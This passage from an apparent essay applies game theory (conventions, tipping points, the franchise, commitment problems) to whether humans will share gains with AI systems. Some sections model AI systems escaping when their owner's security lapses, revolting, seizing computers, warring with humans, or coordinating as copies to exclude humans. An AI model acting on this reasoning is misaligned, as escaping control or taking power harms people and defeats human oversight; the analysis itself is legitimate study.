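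In the simulations by Axtell and colleagues, neither group had an advantage at the start. Bruner showed in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* that a group can end up with less merely because it is smaller. Members of a minority meet members of the majority much more often than the reverse, so the minority adapts faster, which can be a disadvantage.

In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) compares this to the game of Chicken. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

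The 4-5-6 game works similarly when no convention exists yet. Against partners who are equally likely to demand 4, 5 or 6, demanding 4 yields 4, demanding 5 yields about 3.3 on average, and demanding 6 yields 2. The group that learns faster therefore starts demanding 4. The slower group then learns that it does better by demanding 6, and the unequal convention becomes established.

The effect depends on which demands are possible. If they are 2, 5 and 8, the same calculation gives 2, about 3.3 and about 2.7, respectively. Fast learners then tend to demand 5, and they do better demanding 8 than 2. O'Connor found that in games with a low demand below 3, minority status became a slight advantage, though the two groups were most likely to divide equally.

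In her simulations, several realistic additions made things worse for the minority. One was risk aversion, which makes a small but certain share more attractive. Another was suspicion of strangers, which she modelled by varying how likely people were to make the highest demand when they first met someone from the other group. In a population where 90 per cent belonged to the majority and the low demand was 3, raising this likelihood increased the proportion of runs in which the majority ended up with the larger share from 20 to about 85 per cent. An existing norm in favour of the majority had a similar effect, because the minority adapted to it before the majority had any reason to change.

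It isn't obvious whether humans or AI would adapt faster. An AI system that serves customers deals with humans all day, while each customer may use one only occasionally. If the system learns from every encounter, it would adapt faster, like O'Connor's minority. But people would adapt faster if they came to spend most of their working day dealing with AI.

A model that stays the same between updates adapts slowly, so it could be the side that can't back down. Whether that helped it would depend on the demand its developer chose for it. A system fixed on demanding 4 would gain nothing from adapting slowly.

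O'Connor describes a related result of Young's, in which the group with the shorter memory gets worse terms in the long run because its members react more readily to the other side's mistakes. This would favour AI systems that keep records of all their dealings and disadvantage those that start every conversation with none.

### Deliberate challenges

People who challenge an unfair convention usually do it on purpose. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, changed the standard model to allow for this. They studied what they call contracts, rules that work only if both sides follow them, such as who gives up a seat on a bus. In their game, both sides get nothing if their choices don't match, whereas in the 4-5-6 game, someone who asks for too little still gets what they asked for.

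Suppose an unequal contract gives humans 6 and AIs 4, and an equal contract gives each side 5. The population can leave either contract in two ways:

| Contract | If AIs depart from it | If humans depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | more than 6/11 | more than 4/9 |
| Equal | more than 5/11 | more than 5/9 |

If departures are random mistakes, the population leaves each contract by the route that needs fewer mistakes. Humans who offer equal terms by mistake end the unequal contract, and AIs that accept unequal terms by mistake end the equal one. In both cases, the side that loses from the change causes it. Hwang and colleagues considered this historically implausible. They cite an experiment in which people departed from their best reply 2.25 per cent of the time when it was also the option they preferred, but 20.85 per cent when it was not.

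If members of each group depart from a contract only when they would gain from replacing it, AIs have to overturn the unequal contract and humans the equal one. With 100 on each side, it takes 55 AIs to overturn the unequal contract and 56 humans to overturn the equal one, so the equal contract is still slightly more stable. With 200 AIs and 100 humans, it takes 110 AIs to overturn the unequal contract but still only 56 humans to overturn the equal one, so the unequal contract is much more stable. A large group is at a disadvantage because so many of its members have to act at the same time.

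This can preserve even a wasteful arrangement. Suppose the unequal contract gave AIs only 2, so that 2 of the 10 went to waste. Overturning the equal contract would then take 72 humans departing from it, while overturning the unequal one would still take 110 of the 200 AIs.

Numbers have the same effect in the 4-5-6 game. With 200 AIs and 100 humans, it takes 34 AIs to upset the convention that favours humans, but still only 21 humans to upset equal division. The tendency towards equality therefore disappears once there are more than 1.2 AIs for every human, provided each AI acts independently.

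Hwang and colleagues assume that members of a group decide separately. This assumption is important because copies of one AI model might all make the same decision, in which case being numerous would not put them at a disadvantage.

Challengers also give up payoffs while they hold out. In the 4-5-6 game, an AI that holds out for 5 gets nothing until humans give way, when it could have had 4 a round. If humans give way after k rounds, holding out is worthwhile only if 5δᵏ is at least 4. δ must be at least 0.8 for one round and about 0.98 for ten. Even a patient AI would rather let others hold out and then enjoy the result, though copies that shared a single goal would not have this problem.

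Unequal conventions can survive repeated challenges. Many European languages have a familiar and a respectful word for "you", such as *tu* and *vous* in French. *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2017) reports that unequal use of these words was the norm in many Indo-European languages for at least 500 years, although egalitarians kept contesting it.

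### Tipping points in experiments

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a determined minority can overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person named it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', yet every group soon agreed on a name.

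The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, most of the others switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

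A minority of a quarter can be enough because people judge by their own recent encounters. A memory of about 12 encounters fitted the participants' choices well. If a quarter of a person's partners are confederates, the chance that most of the last 12 used the new name is about 1.4 per cent. If 15 per cent are, the chance is about 0.07 per cent. Each person who switches makes it more likely that others will, so a small difference in the size of the minority can grow into a large one.

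Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25 per cent threshold to be universal. In their model, a longer memory raises it, though it stays well below half. More importantly for AI, the names in the experiment were arbitrary and nobody lost anything by switching. In the 4-5-6 game, humans who move to equal division permanently lose 1 per round, so they have a reason to resist that the participants lacked. The experiment is better evidence that tipping points exist than of how many AIs, or human supporters of AI, would be needed to reach one.

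Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a similar naming game with language models in place of people. The models settled on shared conventions without central direction, and committed minorities could overturn an established convention. A population could favour one convention even when the individual models showed no bias towards it, so testing an AI system on its own may not reveal which conventions many copies of it will adopt together.

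But these models were choosing names among themselves, with no human partners who stood to lose. The study is evidence that AI systems can form and change conventions, but not that they would demand a larger share from humans or that humans would give way.

Centola and colleagues warn that governments and organisations could use confederates to shift conventions online. AI could make this easy, because a company that ran a quarter of the agents in a market could create a committed minority overnight by changing their instructions. That minority could demand better terms for AI or try to bring back worse ones.

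## Whether a minority that cooperates with AI can spread

The minorities in the previous section changed a convention through chance mistakes or by refusing to give way. A minority can also grow because its members do better than everyone else and others copy them. In a society that excludes AI, people who deal fairly with it could become more common in this way if they do better than those who exclude it. At first, though, nearly everyone they meet will exclude AI and may punish them for including it.

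### Reciprocators among defectors

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton studied a similar problem in 1981, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If everybody else always defects, one person who cooperates only loses by it, however patient they are. But Axelrod and Hamilton showed that a small group can gain by cooperating if its members meet one another often enough.

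Their newcomers play tit-for-tat, which means that they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. After every round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, so 1 in every round is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 in total. The possible pairings then give:

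- two defectors: 10 each
- a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector: 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 9 in total
- two tit-for-tat players: 3 in every round, or 30 each

Newcomers who have a share p of their dealings with each other average 30p + 9(1 − p). The defectors hardly ever meet a newcomer, so they average 10. The newcomers do better when 21p > 1, that is, when p exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

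The threshold is low because a newcomer loses 1 by meeting a defector and gains 20 by meeting another newcomer. In general, p must exceed the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. If the chance of another round is 50 per cent, the loss is still 1 but the gain falls to 4, so the threshold rises to 1/5.

Newcomers have to meet one another more often than they would by chance. If one person in a thousand plays tit-for-tat and everybody meets at random, only about 0.1 per cent of a newcomer's meetings are with other newcomers, and the newcomers fail to spread.

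Defectors can't use the same method to take over a population that plays tit-for-tat. They get 10 from each other and 14 from a tit-for-tat player, while tit-for-tat players get 30 from one another, so clustering only lowers the defectors' scores.

### Why an excluding society is harder to invade

People in an excluding society already cooperate with one another, so newcomers who include AI have less to offer each other. In the earlier game of enforced exclusion, excluders get 8 a round, 5 from taking and 3 from cooperating with one another. Includers get 6 from sharing with an AI, which brings their total to 9 when they meet one another but only 7 when they meet an excluder, who punishes them by defecting.

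If p is the share of an includer's human dealings that are with other includers, the includer averages 9p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + 2p. Compared with the excluders' 8, an includer gains 1 from each dealing with another includer and loses 1 from each dealing with an excluder, so includers do better only when p is more than 1/2.

This calculation assumes that people know from the start who will punish them. If δ is 0.9 and an includer cooperates once with each excluder before finding out, the threshold rises to about 52 per cent.

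Inclusion gets easier as the group grows, because punishing is costly too. An excluder who defects against an includer gets 5 + 1, or 6. If includers make up a share x of the society and everyone meets at random, includers average 7 + 2x and excluders average 8 − 2x. Includers are ahead once x is more than 1/4, and from then on they no longer need to keep to themselves. A little clustering lowers this figure. If people have a fifth of their dealings with their own kind and the rest at random, includers need to be about 19 per cent of the society. (The numbers in this game are invented, so it is a coincidence that a quarter was also the tipping point in the naming experiments.)

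If nobody punishes includers, an includer gets 6 + 3 = 9 from the first day, so even a single person does better by including AI. A lone includer still comes out ahead if some excluders carry out the punishment, as long as fewer than half do.

All of this holds only if a human gets more from sharing with an AI than from taking from it. In the original share-or-take game, sharing brings the human 3 and taking brings 5. Two includers would then get 6 each and excluders would still get 8, so includers couldn't spread by example, even if they never dealt with an excluder.

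A group can also survive punishment if its cooperation is hard to observe. During the First World War, British and German soldiers who faced each other for long periods often avoided doing serious harm, although their commanders wanted constant attack. Headquarters easily suppressed open truces and court-martialled several soldiers. The two sides then relied on restraint that was harder to detect, such as leaving each other's ration wagons alone or shooting to miss, and neighbouring units did the same after their example. This restraint collapsed when headquarters began to order raids on enemy trenches, because prisoners or casualties showed whether a raid had taken place.

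### Instability in both directions

Axelrod and Hamilton's result suggests that cooperation, once established, is safer than defection. Boyd and Lorberbaum cast doubt on this in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987). They argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that doesn't choose at random, is evolutionarily stable in this game. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does better than any rival that is still rare.

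When everyone in a population of tit-for-tat players cooperates, nobody has occasion to retaliate, so people who would never retaliate do just as well. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains that these unconditional cooperators can become common by chance, which allows defectors to spread. With the payoffs above, a defector gets 50 from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a tit-for-tat player. Once more than 4/9 of the population cooperates unconditionally, a defector averages more than the 30 that everyone else gets.

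García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, and it can also lead from defection to cooperation. In a population of defectors, some people can play suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's last move. They behave exactly like the defectors until somebody cooperates with them. A newcomer who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies can draw them into cooperation. With the same payoffs, this newcomer does better than the defectors once suspicious players make up about 10 per cent of the population.

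*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) showed that in repeated games where individual and collective interests conflict, such a path leads out of every equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue. In simulations with an unlimited range of strategies, populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection.

How much time populations spend in each state is less certain. Van Veelen and Garcia (2010) expected them to be reasonably cooperative on average. But *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) reports that with repetition alone, defection was substantially more frequent than cooperation. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) also reports that repeated interaction does not reliably support cooperation, because strategies of "ambiguous reciprocity", which most models leave out, undermine it.

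Gintis objects that people who never punish anyone can become common by chance. This is an indirect invasion, and it threatens both the enforced exclusion of AI and norms that protect AI.

Under the earlier rule that protected AIs too weak to withhold their work, each human got 7 a round. A human who breaks that rule by taking from the AI gets 5 from the AI, 3 from each human who overlooks the breach and 1 from each human who punishes it. Breaking the rule therefore yields more than following it if more than half of the other humans overlook the breach.

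A cluster of excluders could also overturn this rule without any drift. They would get 8 when dealing with one another and 6 when dealing with people who punished them, for an average of 6 + 2p. This exceeds 7 when p exceeds 1/2, the same threshold that includers face under enforced exclusion.

Tit-for-tat players are safe from clusters of defectors because mutual cooperation gives them more than defectors can get from one another. A rule that includes AI has this protection only if it gives humans more than any other arrangement would. If humans can get more by cooperating with one another and taking from AI, people who exclude AI have the advantage.

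Some conditions make an arrangement more stable than these results suggest. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if people always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible history of play. This supports the earlier point that occasional breaches of a norm expose people who won't punish.

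*In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) reports that if more complex strategies lower a player's payoff even slightly, constant defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy with a uniform barrier against invasion. Keeping track of who has dealt with AI, and who failed to punish them, is more work than always defecting. This extra work would weaken any norm that depends on record-keeping, whether it excludes AI or protects it.

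### Neighbours and groups

People deal mostly with neighbours, colleagues and regular customers rather than meeting at random. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* reports that when people meet repeatedly and are even slightly more likely to meet others of their own type, cooperation reaches high levels. Julián García, one of its researchers, described the conditions as "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition" in *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012). But where the structure of the population already makes cooperation very likely, too much repetition can do harm, because reciprocity can also protect defectors from invasion.

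Researchers have found similar effects on networks. In one standard model, individuals die at random and their neighbours compete to fill the empty place. When differences in payoff only weakly affect who succeeds, cooperation can spread if the recipient's gain, divided by the helper's loss, is greater than the average number of neighbours. Help that gives the recipient 5 units and takes 1 from the helper can therefore spread among people with four neighbours each but not among people with six. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) finds that spatial structure can sustain some cooperation even when selection within each group works weakly against it.

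But population structure can also favour a group that cooperates only with its own kind. *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism* examines a simulation by Ross Hammond and Axelrod in which agents evolved to favour others with the same arbitrary marker. The agents dealt only with their immediate neighbours, who were mostly their clones, and the marker roughly indicated which agents were clones. Agents that could identify their relatives more accurately did even better. A person's human neighbours are not copies of that person, so the simulation gives little reason to expect that favouring humans over AI would prevail. The simulation fits AI systems better, since many of them are copies of one another.

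However, contact between groups can help cooperation spread. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of universal cooperation*, found that when people frequently dealt with other groups, they began to reward anyone who cooperated for everyone's benefit, regardless of group. This was harder when there were many small groups. *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* adds that cooperation stays within each group when groups have few repeated chances to deal with one another. Keeping apart from excluders protects includers while they are few, but it may also give excluders little opportunity to learn that inclusion benefits them.

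Includers could keep more contact with the rest of society if they were good at recognising one another. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces a player called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which infers what its partners value from their actions. It adds its partner's payoff to its own, weighted by its confidence that the partner has the same values. If it is 80 per cent confident, it counts each point the partner gets as 0.8 of a point for itself.

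In simulations with populations of ten, a player who helped lost 1 point and the recipient gained 5 on average. The Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair played at least three games. It also did well when players never met twice, if enough of them could observe one another's choices.

This kind of player judges partners by their behaviour, not by whether they are human. However, it sorts them into a few types, such as selfish, altruistic or like itself, and might misjudge an AI whose goals matched none of these.

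### Who could form such a group

The minority could be a group of firms that let AI systems keep a share of what they earn. If other firms refused to deal with them, each would need to do more than half of its business within the group. A chain of suppliers and customers could do this more easily than a shop that serves the general public.

A country or state might find it easier, because its residents already deal mostly with one another. Suppose it required everyone to share with AI, and foreigners punished its residents for doing so. If 80 per cent of residents' dealings were domestic, they would average 8.6, more than the 8 that excluders get elsewhere. A small trading state with only 40 per cent domestic dealings would average 7.8 and fall behind.

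Both examples assume that sharing is worth 6 to a human and taking 5, but in the original game sharing brings only 3. Letting AI systems choose whom they work for could close the gap. If a human who shares attracts two AI systems for every one that works for a human who takes, sharing brings 3 from each, or 6 in total. A small group could gain this way only if each member had enough work for the extra systems.

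AI systems also need the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, because an AI whose owner can confiscate its share has no reason to prefer a human who shares. A firm could promise not to confiscate the share, but while the law treats AI as property, a later manager or new owner could break the promise. A government could protect the AI's earnings by law, which gives countries another advantage over firms.

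AI systems might also form a group by trading with one another. Copies of one model could recognise each other easily and might not need human partners to start. But if their owners collected the proceeds, this would be cooperation among the owners. If the systems kept the proceeds, humans and AI could end up as two separate groups, each cooperating only among its own members. AI would be better off than under exploitation but still excluded from cooperation with humans.

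### A visible commitment to cooperate

People could also use AI to commit themselves to cooperating with one another. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) analyses what happens to a cooperative minority that does this. It shows how a visible commitment can help the minority cooperate but also expose it to exploitation. The AI in the model only acts for a person and has no payoff of its own, so the model doesn't show whether humans would share anything with AI.

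People in the model meet once, at random, and play a prisoner's dilemma. In Ao and Wu's example, the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some people are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation and cooperate if they think their partner is at least 50 per cent likely to. Nobody can tell which type their partner is. If conditional cooperators are less than half of the population, they don't trust anyone enough to cooperate, and everyone defects.

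Each person then chooses an AI to act for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Each person sees the other's choice of AI before acting, so a conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI can safely cooperate.

Suppose nobody uses moral AI yet. A conditional cooperator who adopts it gains 5 when they meet another conditional cooperator, because mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3 to them and mutual defection only 1. They lose 1 when they meet a selfish person. If conditional cooperators are a share x of the population, adopting moral AI is worthwhile when 5x > 1 − x, or x > 1/6.

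Between 1/6 and 1/2, moral AI therefore produces cooperation that would not otherwise occur. Ao and Wu call this range the activation region. In general it is

(P − S)/(R + b − S) < x < (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S)

where T, R, P and S are the four payoffs from highest to lowest and b is the extra satisfaction.

Selfish people never choose moral AI, but they benefit when others do. If conditional cooperators make up a third of the population, the model implies that 60 per cent of those cooperators adopt moral AI. Selfish people then get an average payoff of 1.8 and conditional cooperators get 1.16, not counting the extra satisfaction, compared with 1 for everyone without moral AI.

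Ao and Wu describe moral AI as "self-liquidating". In the model, types with higher material payoffs become more common over time, so conditional cooperators decline until they are a sixth of the population, and by then nobody wants moral AI any more.

When the commitment is harder to see, fewer people find moral AI worth using, so selection against conditional cooperators ends sooner and more of them remain in the long run. If people can see a partner's AI only half of the time, adoption stops when the share of conditional cooperators falls to 1/3, instead of 1/6. Rare failures of the AI's constraint have the opposite effect. Users still gain their partners' trust but can sometimes defect, so moral AI remains attractive when conditional cooperators are scarcer.

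AI agents may soon be able to show one another what they are. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that requires an agent to provide an "Agent Card" describing its identity, provider and capabilities. The card doesn't certify that the agent can't cheat.

A tit-for-tat player loses to a defector only once and then retaliates. Users of moral AI have no later round in which to retaliate, so they can protect themselves only by refusing to deal. Ao and Wu found that if people can see a partner's AI and then turn the partner down, there is an equilibrium in which everyone adopts moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Even selfish people adopt it, because nobody will deal with them otherwise. Everyone gets a payoff of 3, and conditional cooperators no longer decline.

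The right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome, since other equilibria still favour selfish people. People who include AI would face the same uncertainty. They could agree to deal only with each other, and selfish people might then include AI too, to keep their trading partners. But people who exclude AI can also refuse to deal with those who include it. While includers are few, each of them would lose more partners than each excluder would.

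## What happens when AI's bargaining power grows

Whether people gain by cooperating with AI depends partly on what AI systems could get without them. The earlier examples mostly set that payoff at 0. An AI would have a better alternative if it had its own computing time, a second buyer for its work or other AI systems to trade with, and humans would then have to offer it better terms.

### The outside option as a limit on exploitation

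In the share-or-take game, let w be the AI's payoff in a round when it withholds its work. If w is at most 1, humans can take in every round, because the AI still does at least as well by working.

Once w exceeds 1, the AI leaves if humans always take. If humans take in a fraction t of the rounds and share in the rest, the AI averages 3 − 2t per round. It stays only if this average is at least w, so t can be at most (3 − w)/2.

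| AI's payoff from withholding (w) | Most rounds in which humans can take | AI's average | Humans' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | all | 1 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 25% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | none | 3 | 3 |
| more than 3 | the AI leaves | w | 0 |

These are the harshest terms possible, and the folk theorem implies that patient players can come very close to them. For example, when w is 1.8, humans can alternate between sharing and taking if δ is at least 2/3. In the rounds when humans take, the AI accepts 1, even though leaving would bring 1.8, because it expects 3 in the next round. Patient players can also sustain every gentler arrangement, up to constant sharing.

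The AI leaves at w = 3 only because humans in this game can't offer it more than half. Working produces 6 in total, so if humans could offer a larger share, both sides could gain from a deal until w reached 6.

A higher w also makes the AI's threats more credible. Once w is above 1, refusing to work is the AI's best response to taking, so its threat to end all dealings is credible. Both sides would still gain by forgiving a breach, but the AI has less to lose by refusing to forgive.

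If humans exploit AI as much as they can, they lose 1 per round for each unit that w rises above 1. With a δ of 0.9, keeping w at 1 instead of 2 is worth a discounted total of 10 to them, so they have a reason to spend money on keeping it low. They could forbid AI systems to own anything, or refuse to rent computers to a system that had left its owner. A very capable AI might therefore have no better alternatives than a weak one. The same is true of an AI whose designers have made it want only to serve.

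### Why a ruling group might share power

Rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poor people the vote, although they could expect the poor to use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the elites did this to prevent revolution, and that lesser concessions would not have worked.

In their model, the poor can revolt only in some periods, such as economic crises. The elite can respond by redistributing money or by extending the vote. But once the threat of revolt has passed, the elite have no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this. If the poor have the vote, they control taxation and can continue the redistribution even when they can't revolt.

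The share-or-take payoffs illustrate the same problem for AI. Suppose an AI can escape and get 2 in every round from then on, but only when its owner's security lapses, which happens in each round with probability q. Humans share during a lapse and take at all other times. If the AI stays during a lapse, it gets 3 in that round and an average of 1 + 2q in each later round. With a δ of 0.9, staying is at least as good as escaping only if q is at least about 0.44. If lapses are rarer, humans have to offer something that lasts, such as enforceable rights that give the AI 3 in every round.

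A group that can threaten its rulers more often may be less likely to gain political rights, because the rulers' promises to it are more credible. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state without real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. This suggests that an AI system with a brief chance to escape might insist on legal rights, while one that could leave at any time might settle for good treatment.

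Humans could also share for now and promise rights at the next lapse. An AI that believed them would accept this if q were at least about 0.07. But humans would have the same reason to postpone at the next lapse, so the AI couldn't rely on the promise. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on a correction that Acemoglu and Robinson later made to their main proposition.

The main version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model also leaves out the kind of strategy the folk theorem depends on, because players respond only to the current situation and not to past conduct. When Acemoglu and Robinson allow responses to past conduct, temporary redistribution prevents revolution in more cases, but it still fails if opportunities to revolt are rare enough.

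### What the historical record supports

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The first reform followed two decades of unrest, including the Swing riots of 1830, and the second came a year after riots in Hyde Park. The 1867 reform raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent by 1927. In Sweden, the conservatives accepted a wider franchise in 1918, when workers' protests looked to them like the start of a revolution.

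Acemoglu and Robinson consider other explanations. Ideas about equality had spread across Europe long before most of these reforms, so they don't explain the timing well. Party rivalry doesn't explain the reforms well either. The British Conservatives passed the 1867 reform, which added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where their support was strongest, and they lost the next election.

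They accept that values mattered more when women gained the vote, since this did not shift much wealth from rich to poor. If the same holds for AI, moral conviction might be enough to win it protection from cruelty, which people could grant with little sacrifice, but not a large share of what it produces.

They also quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying that his reform aimed to prevent the necessity of revolution. *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne 2024) argues that by "revolution" Grey meant sweeping electoral change, such as universal suffrage, not an uprising. This weakens the case that Grey himself acted out of fear but does not affect the evidence from the riots.

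In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the seats that reformers won in 1831. They concluded that the violence helped the reformers win a majority. Saiegh disputes this in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*. Aidt and Franck's conclusion rests on estimates two to five times as large as those from a simpler method, and Saiegh attributes the gap to their assumption that riots had the same, steadily increasing effect everywhere.

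The House of Commons passed the first version of the Reform Bill in March 1831 by a single vote, 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform were important influences on that vote. Some members also backed the bill because their counties stood to gain seats.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats of revolution systematically led to reform in Europe and Africa. But Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined all the democratisations between 1800 and 2015 and found less support for theories in which rulers choose democracy deliberately. Depending on how he defined democratisation, these theories, including Acemoglu and Robinson's, together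 fitted 22 to 39 per cent of cases, while mistakes by rulers contributed to 67 to 85 per cent. Some rulers underestimated the opposition, and others called elections they expected to win.

These figures depend on Treisman's reading of each case, but he also cites another researcher who studied 16 Western democratisations and found clear evidence in only two that fear of revolution had led to reform. Unrest often precedes democracy, but rulers less often share power because they have calculated that peace requires it.

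Even when rulers share power, they may take it back, though Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the vote is permanent. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Political inclusion also does not guarantee a larger share of the wealth. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy can change fiscal redistribution and the structure of the economy in ways that have ambiguous effects on inequality.

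### Why insiders may keep the door closed

The vote is a credible concession because it is permanent, but that permanence can also be a reason to refuse it. In 2012, Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled groups whose current members decide who may join and how much power newcomers will have. Members may reject a change they would otherwise like because it would give power to people who would then make a further change the members dislike. In one of their examples, the elite of an absolute monarchy would prefer a constitutional monarchy but keep the existing regime because they expect a constitution to lead to democracy.

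Suppose humans get 5 a round by excluding AI. Partial inclusion would bring them 6, because AI systems with some rights work better. But after one round the AI systems would use their new position to win full inclusion, and humans would get 3 from then on. The two streams are:

- exclude: 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + …
- include partially: 6 + 3δ + 3δ² + …

If humans accept partial inclusion, they gain 1 now and lose 2 in every later round, so they refuse when the discount factor δ exceeds 1/3. At a δ of 0.9, exclusion is worth 50 to them and partial inclusion 33. Patience usually helps cooperation in repeated games, but here it gives humans more reason to exclude AI.

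They would accept partial inclusion if it lasted long enough. At a δ of 0.9, 11 rounds with a payoff of 6 would make up for a payoff of 3 in every later round. People who want to include AI therefore have a reason to make partial inclusion hard to extend, as Salib and Goldstein do by proposing contract and property rights without a right to reproduce. But AI systems that accept such limits while they are weak may challenge them later.

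Excluding AI is worth 50 to humans only if it is safe. Suppose that in each round there is some chance that the excluded AI systems will revolt before the next round and leave humans with nothing. At a δ of 0.9, humans do better to include AI once that chance exceeds about 5.7 per cent, even though they will end up with 3. Whether humans include AI therefore depends on how dangerous they think exclusion is. Developers who make AI easier to control reduce that danger, which weakens the self-interested case for inclusion.

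Real insiders don't always see so far ahead. In 8 to 12 per cent of the democratisations that Treisman studied, rulers probably made concessions meant to strengthen the regime that instead undermined it, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. A company might likewise give its AI systems budgets and long-term memory to make them more productive, without intending to give them any bargaining power.

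### Conflict before the shift

An expected shift in power can cause a conflict before the shift happens. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon made this argument about wars between states. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state can't bind itself not to use its future strength. Robert Powell later showed that the same commitment problem underlies several kinds of conflict, and that large, rapid shifts in power make it dangerous. The two sides can fight even if each knows exactly how strong the other is and neither is hostile.

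Suppose humans and AI systems divide 10 units in every round. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of this, so the winner would get 8 units a round. The AI systems have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war now, and will have a 70 per cent chance from the next round on.

If humans attack now, they can expect 7.2 a round. If they wait, they can take at most 10 in the current round. In each later round, the AI systems would accept no less than the 5.6 they could expect from fighting, which leaves humans at most 4.4. At a δ of 0.9, attacking is worth 72 and waiting is worth at most 49.6. Attacking is better for humans whenever δ is above 1/2.

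Both sides would prefer a permanent split of 7.5 for humans and 2.5 for the AI systems to a war now, because humans expect only 7.2 from attacking and the AI systems could expect only 0.8. But the AI systems would have no reason to keep to 2.5 once they were stronger, so their promise to accept it does not prevent the war.

A slower shift is less dangerous. If the AI systems' chance of winning a war started at 10 per cent and rose by no more than about 3.9 percentage points a round, humans with a δ of 0.9 would do better to wait and take a large share for another round. An agreement to slow the growth of AI's power could therefore prevent a war that an agreement on dividing the proceeds could not, if each side could check the other's compliance.

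AI systems can also be the side losing bargaining power, as when a system expects its developer to delete it or find better ways of controlling it. Better control may make humans safer in the long run but put them at greater risk just before it arrives.

Uncertainty about motives is another possible cause of war. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, discuss Totschnig's argument that humans and advanced AI could go to war even if both were well disposed, because for a time each could eliminate the other. Totschnig thinks humans' best option would be to surrender first if the AI is reasonably likely to have cooperative motives. Mossakowski and Grass find this too pessimistic because his model gives each side a single choice between attacking and surrendering, whereas humans could show over time that they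 are willing to cooperate.

Their reply helps with uncertainty about motives, because repeated good conduct is evidence of what a party wants. It helps less with Fearon's problem, because the humans in the example above might know that the AI systems are sincere today and still expect them to demand more after the shift in power.

### AI systems that exclude humans

If AI systems came to have most of the bargaining power, they could cooperate with one another and exclude humans. In some ways, AI systems resemble nations more than individual people. A person can't dominate a large group without help, because a few others acting together can stop them, and hardly anyone thrives alone. A nation can survive with little outside trade, as Japan did under the Tokugawa shoguns, and it can seize and use another nation's land and industry. An AI system could similarly add captured computers to its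 own.

AI systems might also deal mostly with one another, since they communicate much faster than people do. This would weaken any threat humans could make. Suppose an AI gains 2 by taking from a human in one meeting and loses 3 in every later meeting because the human refuses to deal with it again. If they meet in every round, the threat deters the AI when δ is at least 2/5. If they meet only once every n rounds, δⁿ must be at least 2/5. At a δ of 0.9, the threat works if they meet at least once every eight rounds, but not if they meet only once every nine.

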